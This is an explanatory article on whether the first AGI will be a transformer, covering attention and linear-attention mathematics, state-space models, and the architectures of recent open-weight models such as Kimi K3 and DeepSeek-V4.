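# Will AGI be a transformer? What the architecture is, what would replace it, and what would count as a break

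## What is a transformer, and what is being claimed about it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by alternating self-attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, with layers that work on each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all leading language models since 2018 descend from it. This raises the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, will also be a transformer. People who answer this question often mean different things by "transformer". Some mean a single mathematical operation, and others mean the whole way companies now build language models. They also do not all mean the same thing by AGI.

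### How the network works

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For English and German, Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The network stores a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. In the smaller of their models, each vector has 512 numbers. They added a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position, because attention takes a weighted average, which is the same whatever the order of its terms.

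A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The names come from database lookups. The query represents the information relevant at a token's position, the key represents what that position offers, and the value represents the content it passes on. This is only an analogy, because training determines what the vectors encode.

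Suppose the current token is "it", and three earlier tokens are candidates for what "it" refers to. The layer takes the dot product of the query for "it" with each of the three keys (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which gives one score per candidate. Say the scores, after the scaling explained below, are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These sum to one. The layer's output for "it" is then 0.67 of the first value vector plus 0.24 of the second plus 0.09 of the third. For all positions at once, the calculation reads:

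Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, so QKᵀ is a square table of every query's score against every key. The layer divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Their keys have length 64, so the layer divides by 8.

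The 2017 model uses multi-head attention, which means that each layer runs eight attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results. A single average would blur together different kinds of relation between words. In a model that writes text, a position must not draw on later tokens, so the layer also applies a mask, which sets the scores for those tokens to minus infinity so that the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

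The per-position layer follows attention. It is a small network that takes each vector separately, expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It uses the same weights at every position and moves no information between tokens. It holds about two thirds of the weights in a layer of the 2017 encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence (2.1 million, against roughly 1 million for attention). A residual connection around each of the two parts adds the part's input to its output, so each layer adjusts a running vector instead of rebuilding it. The original model stacked six such layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation; most later language models keep only the writing half. After the last layer, a matrix and another softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in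 the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Without the KV cache, that repetition would waste a great deal of computation. The mask prevents the computation at each position from depending on later tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same however the text continues. The software can therefore compute them once and store them in the cache. (Queries don't need to be stored, since each is used only at its own position.) The base model of 2017 stores two vectors of 512 numbers in each of six layers, or 6,144 numbers per token. That is about six million numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens and about six billion for a text of a million. Every earlier token remains separately available, but the memory required grows with the text. Linear attention, a variant without the softmax, uses a fixed amount of memory.

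### What it replaced

Before 2017, the standard tool was the recurrent network, particularly the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control what it retains. A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a single vector, the hidden state, at every token. Information from early in the text tends to fade from that state. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review of the field, recounts that researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks to remedy this. Vaswani and colleagues kept attention but removed the recurrence.

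The gain was largely in training speed. A recurrent network must compute the hidden state at token 999 before the one at token 1,000, and so on through the text, and it must work back through the same sequence to learn from its errors. A transformer in training has the whole text, so it can compute all positions in a layer at once, and then all the next-token predictions at once. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions, could already do this, but they needed more steps to connect words that were further apart, whereas attention connects any two positions in one step.

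The larger 2017 model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. An ensemble of Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 26.3 with almost eight times the training computation.

The drawback of self-attention is that its table of scores has n² entries for a text of n tokens. Vaswani and colleagues noted that self-attention needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, which was usually true of single sentences. By their formulas, with vectors of 512 entries, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but nearly 200 times as many for a document of 100,000 tokens. The amount of computation needed for long texts motivates much of the search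 for replacements.

### Five choices that go under one name

People who speak of the "transformer paradigm" usually conflate at least five design choices that engineers can largely vary independently.

One design choice is the sequence mixer, the part that moves information between positions. The 2017 design uses softmax attention. A state-space model, which carries a fixed-size state forward by a linear update, could replace it without changing anything else. Another choice is how to arrange the layers in depth. Vaswani and colleagues stacked distinct layers and used each once per pass, whereas a looped transformer keeps the same mixer but runs the same layers several times on their own output.

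The training objective is the quantity that training improves. For most language models, this is first the accuracy of next-token prediction and later some measure of how good the answers are. A new objective is easy to mistake for a new architecture. In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) raised diffusion models, which learn to recover data from noise, with Sasha Rush. Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech, had publicly bet against Jonathan Frankle that transformers would no longer dominate the field at the start of 2027. He was not sure whether a model built mostly from self-attention blocks but trained with a diffusion objective would count as a transformer, and thought he would have to settle it with Frankle. If the bet is about the mixer, such a model is clearly a transformer.

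The learning rule, which determines how each weight changes during training, is also separate from the architecture. Nearly all current models use gradient descent with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. LSTMs learned the same way, so replacing attention would not necessarily require a new learning rule. A new learning rule could also, in principle, train an ordinary transformer.

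Finally, there are the tools and memory around the model, such as search engines, programs that run code, and files where the system keeps notes. These change what the whole system can do, but they are not part of the network.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the history of the field as a family tree. It runs from neural networks through multi-layer networks, deep learning and the transformer (2017) to training on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024), the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The question is then how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. This is a better question than whether AGI needs "a new paradigm", because the answer can be a matter of degree. But the last two entries don't fit a tree, in which each branch grows out of the one before. Training on human feedback changes the objective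 and doesn't require the transformer's attention mechanism. A future system could replace the transformer and still use both later methods.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak version of the claim that transformers will persist is that the first AGI will still use attention somewhere. The strong version is that today's recipe, with more computation, data and parameters, will produce the first AGI. The strong version implies the weak one, but an AGI with attention layers and an entirely new learning rule would fit only the weak one.

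Both are too loose to test as stated. "Somewhere" would cover a wholly different kind of system that used a small transformer to translate documents. *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold Markets, avoids this by requiring a transformer-like design, variants included, as the "main cognitive component". Another Manifold question, *will the first agi be a transformer*, is judged for systems made of several models by whichever model does most of the reasoning and planning. If public information does not settle the architecture, the answer to that question depends on how the developers describe or market the system. That clause may matter a good deal, because the architectures of the strongest closed models are not public, and a company might have commercial reasons to announce a "post-transformer" model or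 to keep quiet about one.

The strong claim is ambiguous because "today's" recipe keeps changing. The 2022 recipe did not include long chains of thought trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). If every later addition counts as part of the recipe, the claim can never be proved false, so it needs to specify a date and which of the five choices must stay fixed.

Much of the public argument is only about the strong claim. Astral Codex Ten describes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as thinking that the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from large language models, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, as expecting a combination of deep learning with something else. Both men reject the strong claim, but neither position, as described, rules out attention as a component. The same ambiguity appears in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian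 press report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. It lists four weak points of current models: continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after the main training), models of the surrounding world, decision-making and the forming of new concepts. It adds that researchers disagree about whether extensions of existing architectures can fix these weaknesses or fundamentally new approaches are needed. An extension that fixed all four might keep attention and still differ greatly from today's recipe.

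### How the definition of AGI changes the answer

Definitions of AGI go back at least to 1997. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one author that year described systems usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence. Two later definitions show how hard the term is to define. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system must score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

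By their scoring, GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, where the tests include recalling an address the user gave earlier in the day or the plot of a story from the day before. Because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's architecture, its zero is a result for a product and does not by itself establish a limit of the attention mechanism. The result is also a year old, and in *Do we already have AGI?* Todd expects a newer model inside an agentic harness (software that gives it tools and files) to do better, especially on memory.

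Definitions of AGI differ on whether that improvement should count. Suppose a transformer with fixed weights, a very long KV cache and a searchable archive of notes does most paid work better than people do, without supervision. By OpenAI's definition it is AGI, and the strong claim is true, provided that the recipe includes the tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, class long contexts and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. If the archive earns no marks for storage, the system scores at most 90 per cent, and the first AGI is some later system that retains what it learns. That later system might still use attention, because the remedy Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights based on experience, could be attached to a transformer. In that case, only the weak claim would be true.

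Their own tests may not exclude the archive, since a system with good notes could presumably produce the address. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds a related gap in definitions of this type, which do not specify whether performance in response to a prompt is enough.

OpenAI's definition could also be the harder one to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not require a system to act on its own initiative. A model could score 100 per cent on their ten abilities and still not outperform surgeons, electricians or company directors at their work. In that case, the first system to meet OpenAI's definition would arrive later, and the mixer, the learning rule or any other part of the recipe would have more time to change.

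## How does attention turn into a recurrent network?

A transformer that generates text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, while a recurrent network carries forward a state of fixed size. Without the softmax, a few lines of algebra turn attention into a recurrent network. Engineers can describe the resulting family of sequence mixers as attention, as recurrent networks or, in some cases, as state-space models. A future system's name will therefore be a poor guide to how far its design has moved from the transformer.

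### Removing the softmax

Write qₜ for the query at the current token t, and kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i. Leaving out the scaling by √d, softmax attention computes

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

where the sums run over all tokens up to and including t. The layer cannot calculate exp(kᵢ·qₜ) until it has the query, which is why it needs the KV cache and must go through all of it again for each new token.

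Now drop the exponential and the division. The weight of token i becomes the plain dot product of its key with the query, and the output becomes

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀqₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The middle step only moves the brackets, but it changes what the layer has to store. The product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a table that holds every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. All these tables have the same size, so the layer can add each one to a running total S and then discard the key and the value:

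Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

This is a recurrent network whose hidden state is the matrix S. Each token changes S by one addition, and S takes up the same space after a million tokens as after ten.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived this in a slightly more general form. They replaced the exponential with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is a fixed function that transforms each vector separately, and the regrouping works as before. Their φ makes every entry positive, which keeps the weights positive. They also kept the division, using a second running total of the transformed keys. Softmax attention fits the formula too, but its φ would need infinitely many entries, so no finite S reproduces it exactly.

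They tested the design on image generation and speech recognition. It performed about as well as ordinary transformers and generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. However, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) note in *Gated Delta Networks* that plain linear attention falls well short of transformers in language modelling. Most later designs keep the matrix S and change how the layer updates it.

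### Forgetting and correcting

Plain linear attention only ever adds to S. A common remedy is a gate, a number αₜ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token and multiplies into the old state:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Mamba-2, a state-space model, uses essentially this update. An old token's contribution is multiplied by every gate applied since it was written. With a constant gate of 0.99, it falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 100 tokens. With a gate of 0.9, it falls to about 0.003 per cent. A gate near zero clears the memory, which helps when a text changes topic. But the gate shrinks everything in S equally, so the layer cannot delete one outdated fact and keep the rest.

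The delta rule allows such targeted changes. Before writing, the layer reads what S currently returns for the new key, which is Sₜ₋₁kₜ. It then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The strength βₜ, usually between 0 and 1, also comes from the current token. At 0 the memory doesn't change, and at 1 the new value fully replaces the old one if the key has length 1. Reading the new state with the same key gives Sk + β(v − Sk)(k·k), which equals v when β and k·k are both 1. If the key had length 2, k·k would be 4, and with β at 1 the layer would overshoot v by three times the original error. Practical layers therefore rescale keys and queries to length 1. *Gated Delta Networks* found this normalisation crucial to performance, according to *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026).

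Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train simple networks, and it is a single step of gradient descent. Treat S as a small network that should predict the value from the key, and measure its error as

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

which is half the sum of the squared differences. The entry in row i and column j of S affects only the i-th entry of the prediction, in proportion to kⱼ. The slope of L with respect to that entry is therefore (Sk − v)ᵢkⱼ, and all the slopes together form the matrix (Sk − v)kᵀ. Gradient descent with step size β subtracts β times this matrix from S, and that is the delta rule.

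In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare the delta rule with plain linear attention. Plain linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on −(Sk)·v, whose gradient with respect to S is −vkᵀ regardless of what S already contains. The layer therefore writes the full value even when S already returns it correctly. They offer this as an intuitive explanation of why plain linear attention is worse at retrieval.

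The idea is older than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed networks in which a "slow" network with fixed weights continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention, apart from its normalisation, is equivalent to these networks. It also brought the delta rule into linear attention. The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) extends the scheme to Mamba-2 and several other recent designs, which differ only in the rule for updating the fast weights.

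Backpropagation still trains the matrices that produce the keys, values, gates and strengths. The gradient step on S happens while the model processes a text, and S resets to zero for each new text.

### A worked example

Suppose three tokens have the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and the values 3, 1 and 7, and the query is (1,0). The first and third tokens could be successive reports of an account balance, and the second an unrelated fact. Because the values are single numbers, S has only one row. The table shows how S changes under three update rules.

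| State S after | Linear attention | Linear attention with a gate of 0.5 | Delta rule, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1: key (1,0), value 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Token 2: key (0,1), value 1 | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Token 3: key (1,0), value 7 | (10, 1) | (7.75, 0.5) | (7, 1) |
| Output for query (1,0) | 10 | 7.75 | 7 |

Linear attention returns 10 because it adds the two values stored under the same key. With the division that Katharopoulos and colleagues retained (and a φ that leaves the vectors unchanged), the output would be 10/2, or 5, the average of the two. The gate reduces the older balance but also halves the unrelated fact. Under the delta rule, S returns 3 for the third token's key, so the layer adds only the missing 4 and leaves the unrelated fact at 1.

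Unscaled softmax attention gives the three tokens scores of 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which normalise to weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The output is about 4.4, slightly below the average of 3 and 7, because softmax also gives some weight to the unrelated 1. A longer query such as (10,0) would make that weight negligible and bring the output almost to 5. It would still not reach 7, because two identical keys always get the same weight. In a real transformer, information about position normally makes the keys differ, so training can make attention favour the later token.

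The answer 7 is right if the model needs the current balance, but if it needs the sum of the two reports, plain linear attention gives the right answer.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Gates and the delta rule have complementary strengths, so Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh combined them in a layer called Gated DeltaNet. They tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding a passkey in a text of about 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2, which has only the gate, scored 30.4 per cent, a model with only the delta rule scored 98.8, and the combination scored 91.8. On the harder task of finding a long identifier in a text of about 4,000 tokens, the combination did best, with 27.6 per cent against 22.4 for the delta rule alone and 4.6 for Mamba-2.

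Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced, refines the gate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, present it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet that makes better use of a limited memory. The update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

and its parts do the following:

- Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before the current token.
- Diag(αₜ) is a diagonal matrix of forget gates, with a separate number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the key. It shrinks each column of the memory at its own rate.
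- (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, removes a fraction βₜ of what the shrunken memory returns for the new key. It does not touch anything stored under keys at right angles to the new one.
- βₜvₜkₜᵀ writes the same fraction of the new value in its place.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that if all the gates in αₜ are equal, the update is the same as Gated DeltaNet's. In the worked example with strength 1, a single gate of 0.5 would leave the state at (7, 0.5), whereas gates of 0.5 and 1 for the two channels would leave it at (7, 1). With separate gates, some channels can hold information for a long time while others keep only the last few words. The strength βₜ is still one number for all channels.

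The gates also supply information about word order, because older tokens count for less. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, credits the per-channel gates with "positional awareness". In *Stuck on "A"*, Bao (2026) built KDA layers with no separate position encoding.

Bao converted a small trained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, into a mostly recurrent network by replacing 21 of its 28 attention layers with KDA. He then trained the converted model to reproduce the original's internal states and next-token predictions. Its prediction error came close to the original's (2.94 against 2.81), but it scored only 28.8 per cent on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam where the original scored 50.6 per cent and guessing scores 25. On a separate set of questions, the converted model picked option A 81 per cent of the time.

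A short additional round of training, mostly on multiple-choice questions, raised the C-Eval score to 41.3 per cent. Bao takes this as strong evidence that most of the relevant knowledge had survived the conversion. He could not tell whether the remaining gap came from a lack of varied training data or from the architecture, and he converted only one small model. Still, the experiment shows that two layers with closely related formulas can need a good deal of retraining before one can replace the other.

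### When a state-space model is a form of attention

State-space models arrived at a similar update from another direction. They come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a hidden state evolves over time under the influence of an input:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is one number from the input at step t, and the state h is a vector. The matrix A determines how much of the state persists, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads it out.

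Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that a class of these models and a form of masked linear attention are the same computation. Rename B the key, x the value and C the query, and suppose that Aₜ is just a number aₜ times the identity matrix. Working the recurrence back to the start of the text gives

yₜ = Σᵢ (aₜ × … × aᵢ₊₁) (Cₜ·Bᵢ) xᵢ

Each past input counts in proportion to the match between its key and the current query, multiplied by all the gates since then. For all positions at once, this is

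Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ)V

where ∘ means multiplication entry by entry and L is a mask. In plain linear attention the mask holds 1 for the current and earlier tokens and 0 for later ones. In this version, products of gates take the place of the ones. The worked example with gates of 0.5 shows the equivalence. The last row of L is (0.25, 0.5, 1) and the scores are (1, 0, 1), so the output is 0.25 × 3 + 7 = 7.75. The table gives the same number for the recurrent calculation, but this calculation keeps no running state.

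Two algorithms thus compute the same function. The attention-like one builds a table of n² scores for n tokens, and the recurrent one takes n steps with a state of fixed size.

The equivalence holds only under fairly narrow conditions: the attention must have no softmax, the state matrix must be a multiple of the identity, so that the whole state decays at a single rate, and the mask must consist of the matching products of gates, a structure Dao and Gu call 1-semiseparable. They note in a footnote that the connection covers only "certain flavors of attention", so the paper's title is broader than its result.

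The conditions exclude the original Mamba, because different parts of its state can decay at different rates. Mamba-2 doesn't allow this, which Dao and Gu describe as a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training. The conditions also exclude the delta rule and KDA, because the factor I − βkkᵀ is not a multiple of the identity. They exclude the attention in the 2017 transformer because of its softmax.

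The duality largely removes the LSTM's handicap of having to train one token at a time. The state in these newer layers changes by a linear rule, so the software can split the text into chunks, often of 64 or 128 tokens, use the attention-like algorithm inside each chunk, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. Dao and Gu's implementation ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's earlier one. It became faster than a highly optimised version of softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at about 16,000.

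Applying this method to the delta rule took longer, because what the layer writes depends on what the memory already contains. Schlag and colleagues had to train their version token by token. Yang, Wang and colleagues rewrote the delta rule as plain linear attention over corrected values. In the worked example, the corrected values are 3, 1 and 4, and adding those stored under the key (1,0) gives 3 + 4 = 7. They found a way to compute the corrected values chunk by chunk, without building the full state at every token. This let them train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and it predicted text better than Mamba did.

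### What a fixed memory gives up

With keys and values of 128 entries each, the size Bao used, S is a 128×128 matrix of 16,384 numbers. A standard softmax attention head of the same dimensions stores one key and one value, or 256 numbers, for every token, so its cache matches the size of S after only 64 tokens. The cache is about 16 times as large as S after 1,000 tokens and about 16,000 times as large after a million. Many transformers shrink the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. If eight heads share one cache, each head's share matches the size of S after 512 tokens instead of 64, but the cache still grows with the text while S stays the same size.

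This saving limits how much the network can store. Schlag and colleagues point out that a space of 128 dimensions has room for at most 128 keys at right angles to each other. With more keys, some must overlap, and the values stored under them interfere. Suppose the value 3 is stored under the key (1,0), and then the value 1 under the overlapping key (0.6,0.8). For the query (1,0), linear attention returns 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6 instead of 3. The delta rule stores the second value exactly but changes the answer for the first key from 3 to 2.52.

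Softmax attention can suppress this kind of interference. With the query (10,0), the two keys score 10 and 6, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 2.96. A longer query doesn't help linear attention, because it multiplies both contributions by the same factor. Linear attention drops the exponential, so it loses this ability to pick out one close match among many partial ones.

The two kinds of layer also differ in when they select information. A layer with a KV cache keeps everything and selects once the query arrives, while a layer with a fixed state has to select as it processes the text, before the question arrives. Suppose a model reads a contract with 500 clauses and the user then asks about the penalty in clause 212. The cache still holds that clause's tokens. The fixed state holds only what the gates and the delta rule preserved of it, mixed with traces of the other 499.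 *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which linear attention needs no growing cache but the model can no longer retrieve individual past tokens directly.

Schlag and colleagues stress that a growing memory has its own weakness. The pairs in a KV cache never change, so an outdated balance of 3 stays there and competes with the current 7 at every later query. The delta rule removes the old balance from the fixed-size state, but then no query can recover it if the user asks what the balance used to be, whereas the cache can still supply it. Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers largely to preserve this access, so they still need a cache, though a smaller one.

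## What do the strongest models with published designs use today?

Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, no longer use full attention in every layer. Moonshot AI replaces about three quarters of the attention layers with layers that use a fixed-size memory. DeepSeek keeps softmax attention throughout but compresses the KV cache and reads only part of it. MiniMax tried linear attention, returned to full attention in October 2025, and announced a form of sparse attention in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so these examples exclude them.

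### Replacing three layers in four

Moonshot's main evidence for the replacement is an experiment from October 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid model, Kimi Linear, and a full-attention model with the same recipe, so any difference in results should come from the sequence mixer. Kimi Linear is a mixture of experts, a network whose per-position layers contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. It has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Of its 27 layers, 20 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 7 use full attention.

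After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 84.3 on RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, at a length of 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the full-attention model on every task they tried. It also needed up to 75 per cent less KV cache and, with a million tokens of context, generated up to six times as many tokens per second. The memory saving is about equal to the share of layers that keep no growing cache, which is 20 of 27 (74 per cent).

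The baseline was demanding because its cache was already small. Its layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values of all heads from it. However, the test was small in scale, and Moonshot was testing its own invention. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 16 times as many active parameters as the models in the test and trained on about 24 times as many tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some outside support. It compared KDA with the older Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, and KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points and MMLU-Pro by 5. That supports KDA's finer forgetting gates, but both layers are forms of linear attention, so the result doesn't show how either compares with full attention.

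In July 2026 Moonshot scaled the design up to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which leaves 104 billion parameters active. It has 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with MLA, a form of full attention. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists every fourth layer and the last one as full attention.

K3's memory consists of a fixed part and a cache that grows with the text. Each of the 69 KDA layers has 96 heads, and each head holds a 128×128 matrix, so the fixed part contains about 108 million numbers. Each of the 24 full-attention layers adds 512 numbers to the cache per token, or 12,288 across all of them. The cache therefore becomes larger than the fixed part after about 8,800 tokens. At a million tokens it holds about 12.3 billion numbers, about 99 per cent of everything K3 carries forward from the text.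 *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the cache at 22.9 GiB per million tokens, which is still only about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B, an older full-attention model from Meta, would need.

K3 also adds attention across layers. Ordinary residual connections give every layer's output equal weight in the running vector. K3's attention residuals let a layer score the outputs of earlier blocks of layers and take a weighted average of them. Information from layer 10 can then reach layer 80 without being diluted by the outputs of the layers in between. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* summarises Moonshot's results as a small but consistent improvement, for about 4 per cent more computation in training and 2 per cent more in use. At launch, Moonshot advertised about 25 per cent higher training efficiency for less than 2 per cent overhead.

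The most quoted figure about K3 comes from its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), in which Moonshot claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor K2. That would mean roughly the same performance for 40 per cent of the training compute. The figure combines the gains from KDA, attention residuals, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. If attention residuals contribute a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, the other changes together contribute a factor of 2, and KDA's share of that could be large or small. The claim is therefore weak evidence about the sequence mixer, much weaker than the smaller Kimi Linear experiment.

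K3's test scores have a similar problem. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber skills. The outlet speculates that K3 learned partly from the outputs of stronger models. If that is right, some of K3's performance comes from those outputs and is weak evidence about its architecture.

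Other developers have made similar replacements. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and the later Qwen3.5 combine Gated DeltaNet with full attention. Nvidia calls Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra "Hybrid Mamba-Transformer" models in the titles of its 2026 reports. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses KDA. K3's share of full attention is also typical of its year. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds that about one layer in four is the most common share among the 2026 models it surveys.

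### Keeping attention and shrinking the cache

DeepSeek made long texts more efficient to process without using a recurrent layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Both alternate between two kinds of compressed attention.

Compressed sparse attention works in three steps:

1. The layer merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, as a weighted average with weights that it computes from the tokens. Neighbouring groups overlap, so that the boundaries between them lose less information.
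2. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current query with every merged entry. It works with short, low-precision vectors, which makes each comparison cheap.
3. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores and applies ordinary softmax attention to those alone.

For example, if the layer merges tokens in groups of four, a text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries. V4-Flash then reads 512 of them for each query.

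Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, and the query attends to all of them instead of a selected few. These layers cover the whole text in little detail, while the sparse layers cover a few places in more detail. Both kinds also attend to a short window of recent tokens without compression, because nearby words usually matter most. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 layers with an indexer and 20 with the 128-to-1 compression.

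If a user asks about clause 212 of the long contract, a sparse layer in V4, unlike a KDA layer, still has entries for that clause and can select them based on the question. However, it selects them only if the indexer scores them highly, and because the entries are merged, the layer can no longer read the clause token by token.

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per generated token and 10 per cent of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving is larger against an older design. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about 2 per cent of the size needed for a common type of full attention. Nearly a factor of two of this reduction comes from storing most entries with 8 bits per number instead of 16, which is separate from the attention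 mechanism. The savings are much smaller on a short question.

Like Moonshot, DeepSeek changed the residual connections, which had changed little since 2017. V4 carries several running vectors in parallel and mixes them between layers. Earlier attempts at this became unstable in deep networks, so V4 uses a mixing matrix with non-negative entries, in which each row and column sums to one. This prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. DeepSeek nevertheless describes V4 as retaining the transformer architecture.

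The Flash line dropped V4's combination of two attention types after one generation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer model without heavy compression. Two layers use only the window of recent tokens, and the other 38 use a revised form of compressed sparse attention. Several layers share one cache, and some reuse an earlier layer's selection of entries. The upper 20 layers build their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip most of the computation in those layers. As a result, the model activates 8 billion parameters when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

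V4.1-Flash's long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token. K3's full-attention layers need 24,576 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, about 28 times as much. DeepSeek stores its main entries at 4 bits per number, but K3's cache would still be about seven times as large at that precision. V4.1-Flash therefore needs less cache than K3, even though it uses softmax attention in every layer and three quarters of K3's layers are recurrent. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, without the usual first phase of full attention.

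### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The best-known evidence against linear attention is that MiniMax built a large model with it and then returned to full attention. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, used Lightning Attention, a fast form of linear attention without the delta rule. According to the website *Interleaved Attention*, the model has seven of these layers for each softmax layer, so 10 of its 80 layers use softmax attention. MiniMax's reasoning model M1 used the same kind of hybrid. Its successor M2, released in October 2025, has 62 layers, and Raschka found in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that all of them use full attention.

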